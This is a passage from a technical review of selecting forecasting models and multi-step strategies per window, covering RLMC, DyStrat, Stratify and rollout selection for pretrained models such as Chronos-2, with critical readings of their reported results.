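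RLMC beat the validation-chosen model on all four datasets, which no other method in the comparison did. On electricity load, both M3 and FFORMA (86.93) had lower errors than RLMC, although Fu and colleagues write that RLMC beat all the other methods on all four datasets. The 12% gain on air temperature shrinks to 1.2% when they measure percentage errors instead. They average each result over five runs but don't report how much the runs varied, so the gains of about 1% could be noise. The journal version is *Time Series Forecasting via Reinforcement-Learning-Based Model Combination* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

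### Why trial and error is usually unnecessary

A forecaster's choice of model normally has no effect on next week's sales, and Fu and colleagues say explicitly that the weights do not affect the next state. In that case, the value of choosing candidate *k* given the information x is

Q(x, k) = −Rₖ(x) + γ E[V(x′) | x]

where Rₖ(x) is the conditional risk, x′ is the next state and V(x′) is its value. The second term is the same for every candidate, so the best choice is simply the candidate with the lowest conditional risk. The discount factor makes no difference to the decision, and estimating future rewards only adds noise.

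The same reasoning applies to Feng and Zhang's agent. Its state is the name of the model in use, so its choice changes the next state, but it doesn't change any model's future errors. Feng and Zhang considered using the next model's error as the reward but rejected it because that error doesn't depend on the current state. This independence is a reason to treat each choice separately.

Trial and error is also unnecessary because the forecaster has full feedback. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster can compute the loss of every candidate, including those the selector did not pick. In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) study decisions in which the only uncertainty comes from events the decision-maker cannot influence. If the effects of each action are otherwise known, the decision-maker can replay past events with different actions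 and does not need to explore. They describe tuning on held-out data as "akin to supervised learning".

Their example is a choice between two sailing routes before the wind is known. In an east wind, which has a probability of 49%, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. In a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The second route is much better on average, at 26.5 units against 74.5, but the first is faster on 51% of days, so a selector trained only to predict the faster route would choose it. An agent that learns by trial and error has to sail both routes many times, whereas a record of past winds is enough to score both routes for every day in the record.

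Full feedback saves more data when the candidates' losses rise and fall together. Suppose two models' losses have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the windows are independent. An agent that sees only the loss of the model it picks, and picks each model half the time, needs 20 times as many windows to estimate the difference in average loss as precisely as one that sees both losses. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs four times as many. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves stronger learning guarantees for agents that exploit the fact that their actions cannot affect part of the state. In the paper's experiments, such agents also needed substantially less data than standard ones.

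Fu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning explores possible weights more effectively than supervised learning. But when the forecasts and outcomes are known, a program can compute the exact loss for any set of weights, and usually also how to change the weights to reduce it. The critic only approximates this information. It is more useful with RLMC's reward, which changes in jumps and so often stays the same when the weights change slightly, but that problem comes from the choice of reward.

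Comparisons with simple averages do not show whether reinforcement learning helps. In *T2f*, Sousa and Henriques (2026) report that an actor-critic method lowered the percentage error by 18.8% relative to equal weights, but a supervised method that learns weights might have achieved the same. In *FoodRL*, Sharma, Davis and colleagues (2025) forecast donations to food banks with 252 to 294 candidate models and, for one food bank, only 131 months of data. They first tried picking a single model, but this tended to overfit, so they switched to weighting clusters of similar models.

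### Selection by the most similar past period

Medeiros and Pinto (2025), in *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts*, use a four-step method that leaves future rewards out of the update.

1. Summarise the candidates' cumulative squared errors in a few numbers.
2. Find the past period with the most similar summary.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, copy the values stored for that period and pick the candidate with the highest one. Otherwise, use the plain average of all the forecasts.
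4. When the outcome is known, update the value of every candidate.

For candidate *k* with forecast fₖ, the update is

Qₖ ← Qₖ + α [−(y − fₖ)² − Qₖ]

If the copied value is −4, the new squared error is 1 and α is 0.3, the value becomes −3.1. The table therefore holds a weighted average of errors over a chain of similar periods. In practice, the method is nearest-neighbour selection with forgetting and a fallback. Cumulative errors change slowly, so the most similar period may often be a recent one.

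Medeiros and Pinto tested the selector on the 414 hourly series of the M4 competition, using the forecasts of 61 methods for the last 48 hours of each series. The selector's mean squared error was 15.2, 5% lower than the 16.1 of the best competition entry. The comparison appears to favour the selector, because the entrants had to forecast all 48 hours in advance, whereas a selector that works one step ahead can use the methods' errors in the first nine hours to choose a forecast for the tenth. Choosing methods by their recent errors would have been a fairer baseline, since it would have had the same advantage.

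They also tested the selector on 14 series from a survey of professional forecasters of the US economy, where it chose among the average forecasts of three industry groups. The selector had a lower error than the plain average on 12 series, but never by more than 0.7%. It did not beat the best fixed group on any series, though it tied on four. It had the best average rank, 1.93 against 3.00 for the next method, because the best group varied from series to series and the selector's error was usually close to that group's.

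### When a choice has later consequences

Choices of model can't be treated separately if switching has a cost. Suppose a bakery uses model A, model B's expected loss is 0.4 lower a week, and changing models means revising orders at a cost of 1. Switching isn't worthwhile for one week, but it is if B's advantage will last for three. The best choice therefore depends on the model in use and on what is likely to happen later. The bakery still doesn't need to explore, because it can replay past weeks under any switching rule and add up the losses and switching costs.

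Switching costs do much more harm when the forecaster sees only the chosen model's loss, for example because running every candidate would take too much computation. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) summarises the theory. When the forecaster sees every candidate's loss, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee, relative to the best fixed choice, grows with the square root of the number of windows *T*, with or without switching costs. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that when the forecaster sees only the chosen model's loss, switching costs raise this growth to about T^(2/3). A thousandfold increase in the number of windows then multiplies regret by about 100 instead of 32.

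A forecast can also change the data. If the bakery bakes too little because of a low forecast, it sells out and never learns how much it could have sold. It then can't calculate the loss for a model that forecast higher demand, and might have to bake more on some days to find out.

A selector's choices also affect later forecasts when the candidates forecast one step at a time and use the chosen forecast as an input for the next step. In *Dynamic Ensemble for Probabilistic Time-series Forecasting via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2023) feed a sample from the weighted combination of the candidates' forecasts back to such models, so the weights at one step affect all the candidates at the next. On solar power data with three candidates, the forecast loss was 0.284 with this feedback and 0.315 without it. The plain average without feedback had a loss of 0.309, so reinforcement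 learning beat it only with feedback. They did not try feeding the plain average back to the models, so the feedback itself may account for the whole gain.

Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction*, also included the chosen forecast in the next step's input. Their agent picks one of six neural networks to forecast daily demand over 28 days. They compared the agent with stacking, in which a supervised model learns to combine the candidates' forecasts. The table shows the average MASE over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

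| Method | Grocery sales | Snack demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 1.84 (0.25) | 1.59 (0.51) |
| Stacking | 1.83 (0.23) | 1.57 (0.40) |
| Agent with a simple network | 1.89 (0.25) | 1.55 (0.33) |
| Agent with a larger network | 1.79 (0.17) | 1.49 (0.25) |

The agent with the larger network had the lowest error on both datasets, but its lead over stacking was only 2% and 5%, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Benziane and colleagues did not train the larger network with supervised learning, so its design may explain the lead. The agent with the simple network did slightly worse than stacking on grocery sales and slightly better on snacks.

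## Choosing a multi-step strategy for each window

Most of the candidates so far have been different models. A pool can also consist of one kind of model used with different multi-step strategies, which are ways of forecasting several steps ahead. A selector can then choose a strategy for each window.

### Forecasting four steps

Suppose a bakery wants to forecast its sales for the next four days. The table shows how it can do this with each main strategy.

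| Strategy | Models to train | How the forecast works |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | The model predicts day 1, adds the prediction to its input, predicts day 2, and so on |
| Direct | 4 | A separate model predicts each day from past sales alone |
| Multi-output | 1 | The model predicts all four days at once |
| RECMO, blocks of two | 1 | The model predicts days 1 and 2, adds both to its input, and predicts days 3 and 4 |
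| DIRMO, blocks of two | 2 | One model predicts days 1 and 2 and another predicts days 3 and 4, both from past sales alone |
| Direct-recursive | 4 | A separate model predicts each day, using past sales and the earlier predictions |
| Rectify | 5 | A recursive model predicts all four days, and four direct models predict its errors |

RECMO and DIRMO are short for recursive multi-output and direct multi-output. With one-day blocks, they are the same as the recursive and direct strategies, respectively, and with a single four-day block, both are the same as the multi-output strategy.

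Suppose today's sales are 16 loaves above normal, and each model uses only the latest day's excess. On average, half the excess remains after one day, so the recursive strategy forecasts 8, 4, 2 and 1. In the bakery's records, however, 40% remains after two days, 30% after three and 20% after four. Four direct models learn these shares and forecast 8, 6.4, 4.8 and 3.2. RECMO forecasts 8 and 6.4, then starts again from 6.4 and forecasts 3.2 and 2.6. Rectify adds corrections of 0, 2.4, 2.8 and 2.2 to the recursive forecast, which then matches the direct forecasts.

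### Bias and variance

The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts: unpredictable noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data, and variance is the error caused by learning from a limited sample.

Recursion can cause bias because a model trained to predict one step ahead isn't necessarily good at predicting four. Suppose reading errors make up 20% of the variance of a thermometer's readings, and the true temperature's distance from its average shrinks by 10% an hour. If the model uses only the latest reading, the best forecast one hour ahead is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times that reading's distance from the average, where the 0.8 corrects for reading errors. The best forecast four hours ahead is 0.9⁴ × 0.8 = 0.52 times that distance, but recursion gives 0.72⁴ = 0.27 because it applies the correction four times to a single reading. More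 data would not fix this. In *Stratify*, Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024) class the recursive strategy and RECMO as biased, and the direct, DIRMO, direct-recursive and rectify strategies as unbiased.

Recursion does better when the one-step model is correct. Suppose there are no reading errors, and each value's distance from the average is a fraction *b* of the previous value's distance plus a random shock. To forecast four steps ahead, recursion estimates *b* and raises it to the fourth power, while a direct model estimates *b*⁴ from values four steps apart. In large samples, the direct estimate has 23% more variance than the recursive one if *b* is 0.9, and nearly nine times as much if *b* is 0.5.

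The usual summary is therefore that recursion has high bias and low variance, and direct forecasting the reverse. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, question both halves. They first consider a linear model that uses the last two values:

ŷₜ₊₁ = b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁

Applying it twice gives the two-step forecast

ŷₜ₊₂ = (b₁² + b₂)yₜ + b₁b₂yₜ₋₁

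For any direct two-step model with coefficients α₁ and α₂, some one-step model gives the same forecast when applied twice. Its first coefficient, b₁, has to solve b₁³ − α₁b₁ + α₂ = 0, which always has a real solution because it is cubic. The paper concludes that recursion has no extra bias in this case.

This shows that a suitable one-step model exists, but not that training will find it. In the thermometer example, applying a coefficient of 0.85 four times would give the best four-hour forecast, but training on one-hour errors gives 0.72. Using 0.85 instead would make the one-hour forecast worse.

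With nonlinear models, recursion can have the lower bias. If the one-step model also contains the product yₜyₜ₋₁, applying it twice adds terms in yₜ² and yₜ²yₜ₋₁, which a direct model of the same form lacks. Whether these terms help depends on the data. Recursion can also amplify estimation errors. In the single-coefficient example, an error of 0.01 in *b* becomes about 0.029 in the four-step coefficient if *b* is 0.9, but only 0.005 if *b* is 0.5.

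Green and colleagues compared recursive and direct forecasting on electricity transformer data, predicting two steps ahead from 50 past values with a network of only two hidden units. Over 50 runs, recursive forecasts had lower errors on both training and test data, but those errors varied more between runs. Recursion uses the network twice, which may matter most when the network is this small. In their simulations, recursion did better when most of the noise came from real shocks to the series, and direct forecasting did better when measurement errors dominated.

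The best strategy also varies across comparisons on real data. Green and colleagues report that a 1999 study of river flows favoured direct forecasts, while a 2017 study of free parking spaces favoured recursion. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) favoured multi-output strategies on data from a forecasting competition. The best strategy may also change within a series if the amount of noise or the persistence of shocks changes.

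### How DyStrat works

Green and colleagues proposed DyStrat, short for "dynamic strategies", in 2024 to choose a strategy for each window. RLMC, the reinforcement-learning method described in the previous section, partly inspired DyStrat, but DyStrat learns from labels. It has four steps.

1. Train the networks for every strategy on the same training windows.
2. Run every strategy on those windows and label each window with the strategy that had the lowest squared error.
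3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window's past values.
4. For a new window, use the classifier to choose a strategy, and run only that one.

These are hard labels, so they can come from any measure of error.

The experiments used ten datasets, all scaled to between 0 and 1. Four came from electricity transformers: ETTh1 and ETTh2, recorded hourly, and ETTm1 and ETTm2, recorded every 15 minutes. Three covered road traffic, sunspots and Polish energy consumption. The last three were synthetic: a noisy sine wave and two chaotic systems, Mackey-Glass and Lorenz. Every forecaster was a neural network with one hidden layer, usually of 100 units.

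The horizons were 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps. The pool contained RECMO and DIRMO with every block length that divides the horizon, plus direct-recursive and rectify. This gives 9 strategies for the 10-step horizon and 25 for the 160-step horizon. Training all 25 means training about 700 networks, most of them for strategies that use a separate network for each step or short block.

Green and colleagues compared four classifiers: a linear one, a neural network, nearest neighbours and a time-series forest. The forest divides each window into intervals and trains decision trees on summaries such as each interval's average and slope.

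### Results

With the time-series forest, DyStrat had a lower squared error than the best fixed strategy in 94% of experiments, and the average reduction was 11%. The classifiers picked the best strategy far more often than they would have by always choosing direct-recursive, the strategy that was most often the best.

In one test, Green and colleagues removed the best fixed strategy from the pool. The table gives squared errors relative to the hindsight oracle's.

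| Dataset | Best fixed strategy | DyStrat | Share of headroom recovered | DyStrat without the best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 45% | 1.55 |
| ETTh2 | 1.87 | 1.34 | 61% | 1.76 |
| ETTm1 | 2.12 | 1.20 | 82% | 1.30 |
| ETTm2 | 1.43 | 1.19 | 56% | 1.38 |
| Traffic | 1.45 | 1.22 | 51% | 1.35 |
| Mackey-Glass | 1.31 | 1.02 | 94% | 1.20 |

Even without the best fixed strategy in its pool, DyStrat had a lower error than that strategy on every dataset except ETTh1, where its error was 8% higher. The gains therefore don't come just from picking the best overall strategy most of the time. However, the pool contains similar strategies, such as blocks of four and five steps, so removing one may have little effect.

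DyStrat helped most at short horizons. The next table compares the time-series forest with the best fixed strategy on eight of the datasets, using the average errors Green and colleagues published for each horizon.

| Horizon | Average reduction in squared error | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 6% (traffic) | 40% (Lorenz) |
| 20 | 20% | 9% (sine wave) | 29% (ETTh2) |
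| 40 | 11% | 1% (ETTh1) | 18% (ETTm1) |
| 80 | 8% | 0.4% (ETTh1) | 18% (ETTh2) |
| 160 | 7% | 0.3% (ETTm2) | 22% (ETTm1) |

The classifier also has more strategies to choose from at longer horizons, which makes its task harder. Cerqueira (2023) found a similar pattern in methods that combine several models, where dynamic rules tended to do better at short horizons and got worse as the horizon grew.

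DyStrat's gains look smaller with other error measures. Its mean absolute error was 4 to 6% below that of the best fixed strategy. This is roughly consistent with the 11% reduction in squared error, which corresponds to about 6% before squaring. Its mean percentage error was 6 to 20% higher on average, although it was lower in 63% of experiments. The labels came from squared error, which gives little weight to misses that are small in absolute terms but large relative to a value near zero.

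The results also depended on the classifier. At a horizon of 20, the time-series forest and the neural network beat the best fixed strategy on all eight datasets, nearest neighbours did so on seven, and the linear classifier on only two. The linear classifier still picked the best strategy at least twice as often as always using the most frequent winner would have. As in the earlier examples, picking the best strategy more often did not guarantee a lower average error.

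### Why the gains are so large

Most selectors in the earlier sections recovered much less of the headroom than DyStrat, and some recovered none. DyStrat may have done better partly because some of its data contain no noise. The Mackey-Glass and Lorenz series come from deterministic equations, so a long enough window determines the future and therefore the error of every strategy. A selector could then in principle recover all the headroom, and DyStrat recovered 94% of it on Mackey-Glass.

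This doesn't explain the results on real data, where the errors are surprisingly low. In the DyStrat experiments on ETTh1, the best fixed strategy had a squared error of 0.0000175 at a horizon of 10. In the Stratify experiments, the best error with a similar network was 1.30 on a series with a range of 17.42. That is about 0.0043 on a scale from 0 to 1, some 245 times higher than in DyStrat. At a horizon of 80, it is about 770 times higher. The papers may have prepared the series differently, since Stratify merges each dataset's variables into a single series. But DyStrat's lowest fixed-strategy error over the next 160 hours is also less than a quarter of its lowest over the next 10, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead.

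The errors on the noisy sine wave are also hard to explain. Green and colleagues describe the noise as "5% gaussian noise". If its standard deviation is 5% of the wave's amplitude and the noise is independent from step to step, even a perfect forecast of the wave would have a squared error of about 0.0005 after scaling. If it is 5% of the wave's standard deviation instead, the minimum is about 0.00025. At a horizon of 10, the best fixed strategy's error was 0.00016 and DyStrat's was 0.00013, both below either minimum. The noise may have been weaker than described, smoothing may have made it partly predictable, or the test data may not have been fully new to the networks.

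#### The test data and the window length

Green and colleagues kept 10% of each dataset for testing, but they don't say in the paper or its appendix whether this was the last 10% or a random sample of windows. If it was a random sample, the overlap between training and test windows could have inflated DyStrat's results.

The default window length is also unclear, because the paper gives it only as W = 2. Two past values would be very little for a classifier that looks for patterns over intervals, so W may be a multiple of the horizon. In Stratify, the window is 160 values, twice the longest horizon. Green and colleagues say in that paper that recursion needs this many values so that its input always includes at least one real value, but a window as long as the horizon would be enough.

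#### Labels from the training windows

DyStrat labels the same windows it used to train the forecasters, so the labels favour strategies that have memorised those windows. Green and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting but report that the method still worked well on unseen data.

That result is less reassuring if the test windows were close to the training windows, because the memorised patterns would still be useful. Blocked prequential evaluation, described earlier, would avoid this problem, but with 25 strategies it would require retraining hundreds of networks for each block.

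#### Very unequal forecasters

The strategies' errors also differ far more than one would expect from networks of the same kind trained on the same data. The table gives squared errors, in millionths, at a horizon of 160.

| Strategy | ETTh1 | Lorenz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 606 | 167 |
| DIRMO, blocks of 10 | 91 | 270 |
| DIRMO, blocks of 40 | 13 | 481 |
| DIRMO, blocks of 80 | 4 | 545 |
| Multi-output | 94 | 276 |
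| Rectify | 1,080 | 234 |
| DyStrat | 4 | 151 |

On ETTh1, the direct strategy's error is 147 times that of DIRMO with blocks of 80, while on Lorenz it is less than a third of DIRMO's. No strategy in the table is best on both datasets. But the large differences on ETTh1 may also mean that many networks had not finished learning. Green and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, which stop training when the loss has failed to improve by at least 0.0001 for ten passes through the data. Many of the final errors are below 0.0001, so this rule could have stopped networks that were still improving.

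The multi-output results are also puzzling. At a horizon of 160, this strategy should forecast all 160 steps in one block, but on all eight datasets its error is within 5% of the error for DIRMO with blocks of ten. On ETTh1, the error falls steadily as the blocks get longer, then jumps from 4 to 94 for multi-output. If the multi-output forecasts used blocks of ten, the pool lacked a true multi-output strategy, which might have been the best fixed choice on ETTh1.

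Badly trained networks can make selection look more useful than it is. A network that hasn't finished learning makes systematic errors on certain kinds of window, and a classifier can learn to avoid choosing it for those windows. The reachable gap is large because the forecasts differ from the expected outcome in predictable ways. Training the networks longer could remove many of these errors without a selector. Green and colleagues did vary the number of hidden units and found that DyStrat kept its advantage, but only on Mackey-Glass. Choosing between ways to extend a pretrained model's forecast has brought much smaller gains.

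#### The comparison

DyStrat's reported gain is over the best fixed strategy, which performs at least as well as the one a practitioner would have chosen by validation. Its gain over the practitioner's choice is therefore at least as large.

The experiments do not compare DyStrat with an average of several strategies' forecasts. A plain average of the whole pool would do badly, because a few strategies have enormous errors. But an average of the best few, with the same weights on every window, might achieve part of DyStrat's gain, as fixed combinations did in several of the earlier experiments. Without this comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from adapting to the window.

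### Stratify and the choice for a whole task

Green and colleagues' later work on Stratify compares strategies on whole tasks and does not repeat the test of choosing one for each window. Stratify generalises rectify. A base strategy makes a forecast, a second predicts its errors, and the final forecast is their sum. Either part can be RECMO, DIRMO or direct-recursive, with any block length that divides the horizon. At a horizon of 10, this gives ten distinct strategies for each part, or 100 pairs.

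The 1,080 experiments covered 18 datasets, four horizons from 10 to 80 and five kinds of model, with three runs of each combination. In over 84% of the experiments, the best new pair had a lower error than the best existing strategy. Green, Stevens and colleagues (2025) repeat this figure in the journal version. The table shows how the result depended on the model.

| Model | Experiments won by a new strategy | Average reduction in squared error |
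|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70% | 5% |
| Feedforward network | 92% | 14% |
| Transformer | 90% | 15% |
| LSTM | 91% | 25% |
| Simple recurrent network | 97% | 28% |

These comparisons use the strategy with the lowest test error from each group, which favours the larger group. At a horizon of 10, there are roughly ten existing strategies and 90 new ones. If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would be a new one about 90% of the time. This is close to the 92% for the feedforward network, the only model for which Green and colleagues tried all the pairs. They set aside 10% of each dataset for validation, but do not report the test error of a strategy chosen on that data.

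Average ranks across the datasets are better evidence, because a strategy has to do well on many datasets to rank high. With both recurrent networks (the simple RNN and the LSTM), the four best new strategies ranked significantly above every existing one. For all four models tested only with RECMO pairs, the best combination was a base that forecasts the horizon in two blocks and a second model that corrects all the steps at once. No existing strategy was significantly better than another, which supports the view that none is best everywhere.

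The gains were smallest with the random forest, which was often the most accurate model. On the electricity data, even with the best new strategy, the simple recurrent network's squared error was 56% higher than that of a constant forecast at the series' mean, and over 100 times the random forest's. Changing the strategy may therefore help most when the model is poor, as the unequal networks in DyStrat also suggest.

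### Strategies from one trained model

Many recent networks are multi-output by design. All nine architectures tested in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) normally produce the whole forecast at once. However, *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) returns to recursion for long horizons, forecasting in blocks as a compromise between direct forecasting and feeding back one step at a time.

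A trained multi-output model can also supply several strategies without more training. In the procedure described in *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026), the model predicts *H* steps, but the forecaster keeps only the first *s*, adds them to the input, drops the oldest values and runs the model again. Setting *s* = *H* gives the ordinary multi-output forecast, and *s* = 1 gives a fully recursive one. For a horizon of 20, the six values of *s* that divide it evenly give six different forecasts from one model, whereas DyStrat's pool of 13 strategies needs almost 90 networks. The extra forecasts do not always help, and the paper notes that choosing a few of them or learning weights may work better than averaging them all.

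## Choosing how a pretrained model extends its forecast

A pretrained model can often forecast the whole horizon in one call (a single run of the network). It can also make a shorter forecast, which is added to the input before the model is called again. Most systems do this only when the horizon is longer than the model can handle in one call. The model in *t₀* (2026), for example, forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one call and covers longer horizons in chunks of 1,024. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Kim, Lee and Song, 2026) uses a selector to choose the length of each chunk for every window, even when one call would be enough.

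Their main model is Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), which has 120 million parameters. They repeated the main test with Moirai-1.1-R-small, an older and smaller model. Both models stay frozen, so each model's candidates all come from the same weights, whereas DyStrat trains new networks for every strategy.

### Rollouts

Both models forecast in blocks of 16 steps. A week of hourly values (168 steps) takes 11 blocks, the last one cut short. Let *H* now be the number of blocks in the horizon, not steps. A rollout lists how many blocks each call produces. For *H* = 4, the rollout [4] is the one-call forecast and [1, 1, 1, 1] is fully recursive. In [1, 3], the model predicts one block, receives it as input, and predicts the other three in a second call.

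At each of the *H* − 1 boundaries between blocks, the forecaster either starts a new call or doesn't. This gives 2^(*H* − 1) possible rollouts, which is 8 for four blocks, 1,024 for 11 blocks, and 131,072 for the 18 blocks of the longest horizons in fev-bench.

Kim and colleagues avoid trying them all by keeping only one partial forecast of each length. To reach length *K*, they have the model extend each shorter forecast they have kept, adding all the missing blocks in one call. They also have it predict all *K* blocks from scratch in one call. They keep the best of these *K* candidates and move on to the next length. The table shows the search for *H* = 4, with the best candidates made up for illustration.

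| Length | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1] | [1] |
| 2 | [2], [1, 1] | [2] |
| 3 | [3], [1, 2], [2, 1] | [1, 2] |
| 4 | [4], [1, 3], [2, 2], [1, 2, 1] | [2, 2] |

Each candidate needs one new call, so the search takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 calls. It compares only four of the eight complete rollouts. For example, it can't return [1, 1, 2], because it dropped [1, 1] at length 2. With 11 blocks, it takes 66 calls, which produce 55 partial forecasts and 11 of the 1,024 possible complete rollouts.

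The search can miss the best rollout, because a partial forecast with a slightly larger error may be a better input for the next call. To measure the loss, Kim and colleagues used the actual outcomes to choose the best partial forecast at each length, and compared the result with the best of all the rollouts. On 58 tasks with two to 11 blocks, the short search achieved on average 96.7% of exhaustive search's error reduction over the one-call forecast. Nearly half of those tasks have only two blocks, where the search tries both rollouts and so always finds the better one. On the 28 tasks with at least four blocks, the average was 93.2%.

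### A scorer that reads the model's hidden states

The outcomes are unknown when the forecast is made, so a trained scorer chooses among the candidates at each length. The scorer is a neural network with 3.4 million parameters. Its inputs are the model's hidden states, the numbers from which the last layer computes the forecast, with one list for every block of every candidate. It condenses each candidate's lists into one, compares the candidates with one another, and gives each a score.

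Kim and colleagues train it on soft labels, computed from the candidates' losses with a temperature of 0.03. A candidate's loss is its error over the blocks forecast so far, divided by a typical error for the task. If three candidates have losses of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, their labels are 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, so the two with similar losses get almost all the weight.

The training windows all precede the test windows of the same task. The 66 tasks, with up to 10,000 windows each, provide about 1.7 million examples, one for each length of each window. The partial forecasts come from random earlier choices in training but from the scorer's own choices in use, so an early mistake can lead to candidates unlike those in the training data. Kim and colleagues tried adding examples from the selector's own choices, but this did not improve the result.

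Most of the full scorer's improvement came from comparing the candidates with one another. A scorer that used only the hidden states of the one-call forecast reduced the error by 0.04% on average over the 66 tasks, and one that scored each candidate in isolation did no better. With the same training data and voting rule, the full scorer reduced it by 0.31%. The one-call hidden states describe the window, so the window alone seems to contain little information about which rollout will do best.

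### Abstaining when the scorers disagree

A selector that picks the wrong rollout does worse than no selector. One protection is to let it abstain, which normally means not answering when an error is too likely. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) reports that Chow and Hellman were studying this in 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only if it is confident enough to justify the risk. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for no answer, it should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

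Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, apply the idea to forecasting. A selection function s(x) is 1 if the system issues the forecast and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers then describe the system:

coverage = P[s(x) = 1]

risk = E[L | s(x) = 1]

Coverage is the share of forecasts issued, and risk is their average loss. A stricter rule should lower risk, but it also lowers coverage.

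A system that forecasts several steps can also abstain on part of the horizon. In *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting*, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) derive the best abstention rules for a required average coverage. If the system must issue the whole forecast or nothing, it should sum the conditional risks of all steps and abstain when the total exceeds a threshold. If it may stop early, the rule assigns a fixed reward to each step issued, and the system stops where total risk minus total reward is lowest. With risks of 1, 2, 4 and 7 for the next four days and a reward of 3 per day, it should forecast only the first two days.

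In rollout selection, abstaining means using the one-call forecast, so the user always gets a forecast. The level of risk is then irrelevant, and only the difference between rollouts matters. In a stormy week every rollout may have a large expected error, but if one of them is clearly better than the one-call forecast, the selector should still use it. The average gain is

share of forecasts changed × average reduction in loss on those forecasts

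Abstaining contributes exactly zero, which is better than a change that is expected to do harm.

Kim and colleagues first considered how far the best candidate's score exceeded that of the one-call forecast, but in validation this margin barely distinguished helpful changes from harmful ones. They therefore train five scorers that differ only in their random starting point. At each length, the system uses a candidate if at least four scorers choose it, and otherwise keeps the one-call forecast.

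*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) had already used disagreement between separately trained classifiers as a reason to abstain. Its rule was too strict for small groups of models. With five models it abstained on every case, but with 20 it abstained on fewer than 4% of cases on most datasets. Agreement shows that a choice doesn't depend on the random starting point, but it is weaker evidence that the choice is right, because scorers that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes.

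### Results on fev-bench

Kim and colleagues tested the selector on the 100 tasks of fev-bench and measured its gain over the one-call forecast with the benchmark's skill score, which Shchur and colleagues define as one minus a geometric mean of error ratios:

skill = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀₀)^(1/100)

Here each *r* is the selector's MASE on a task divided by that of the one-call forecast. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. The 95% intervals in the table come from resampling the benchmark's tasks with replacement 20,000 times and recomputing the score each time. The oracle uses the same search but picks the winners by the actual outcomes.

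| Tasks | Gain with Chronos-2 | Gain with Moirai | Oracle's gain with Chronos-2 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.20% (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.23% (0.07 to 0.40) | 3.25% | 6% |
| 30 with 2–3 blocks | 0.05% (−0.16 to 0.39) | 0.25% (−0.16 to 0.69) | 2.29% | 2% |
| 17 with 4–8 blocks | 0.34% (0.04 to 0.73) | 0.59% (0.14 to 1.16) | 4.53% | 8% |
| 19 with 9 or more blocks | 0.68% (0.17 to 1.25) | 0.28% (0.07 to 0.51) | 9.13% | 7% |

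The other 34 tasks have only one block, so there is nothing to choose. With Chronos-2, the selector changed at least one forecast on 49 tasks, doing better on 29 and worse on 20. On the median task, it changed only 5 to 12% of the forecasts, depending on the number of blocks. On the longest horizons, it never chose a fully recursive rollout. When it used two calls on longer horizons, the first chunk was shorter than the second about twice as often as it was longer.

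Energy tasks account for nearly all of the gain with Chronos-2. Among tasks with more than one block, the 21 energy tasks gained 0.97% on average, while the other 45 averaged about zero. Two tasks, hourly data from the European grid and daily data from the Texas grid, provide almost two fifths of the total gain. On the hourly European data, the selector lowered the MASE from 0.538 to 0.518, and the oracle lowered it to 0.455. The benchmark also includes the European data sampled every 15 and 30 minutes, and the selector improved the forecasts on both. The uncertainty intervals treat such related tasks as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

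No fixed rule did as well as the selector. Fully recursive forecasting raised the error on all 19 of the longest tasks, by 10.7% on average. Forecasting in chunks of four blocks did about as well as one call on average, with better results on some tasks and worse on others. Kim and colleagues then used validation data to choose the best of four fixed schedules for each task. On the 66 tasks where there was a choice, this did 0.25% worse than always using one call, with an interval from 0.60% worse to 0.04% better. Any advantage of the other schedules seems to change from window to window.

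Averaging did not help either, although it beat picking a single forecast in many of the earlier experiments. On the 66 tasks, the plain average of the four schedules' forecasts had a 0.83% higher error than the one-call forecast. One of the four is usually better than the other three, and all four come from the same network, so their errors probably cancel less than those of separate models would. Kim and colleagues tried only the plain average and the median, not learned weights.

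The next table shows how the voting rule affects the gain with Chronos-2. Where several sets of scorers are possible, the figures are medians over five sets.

| Votes needed | All 100 tasks | 19 longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer, no vote | 0.17% | 1.19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.28% | 1.11% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.21% | 0.69% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.20% | 0.68% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.17% |

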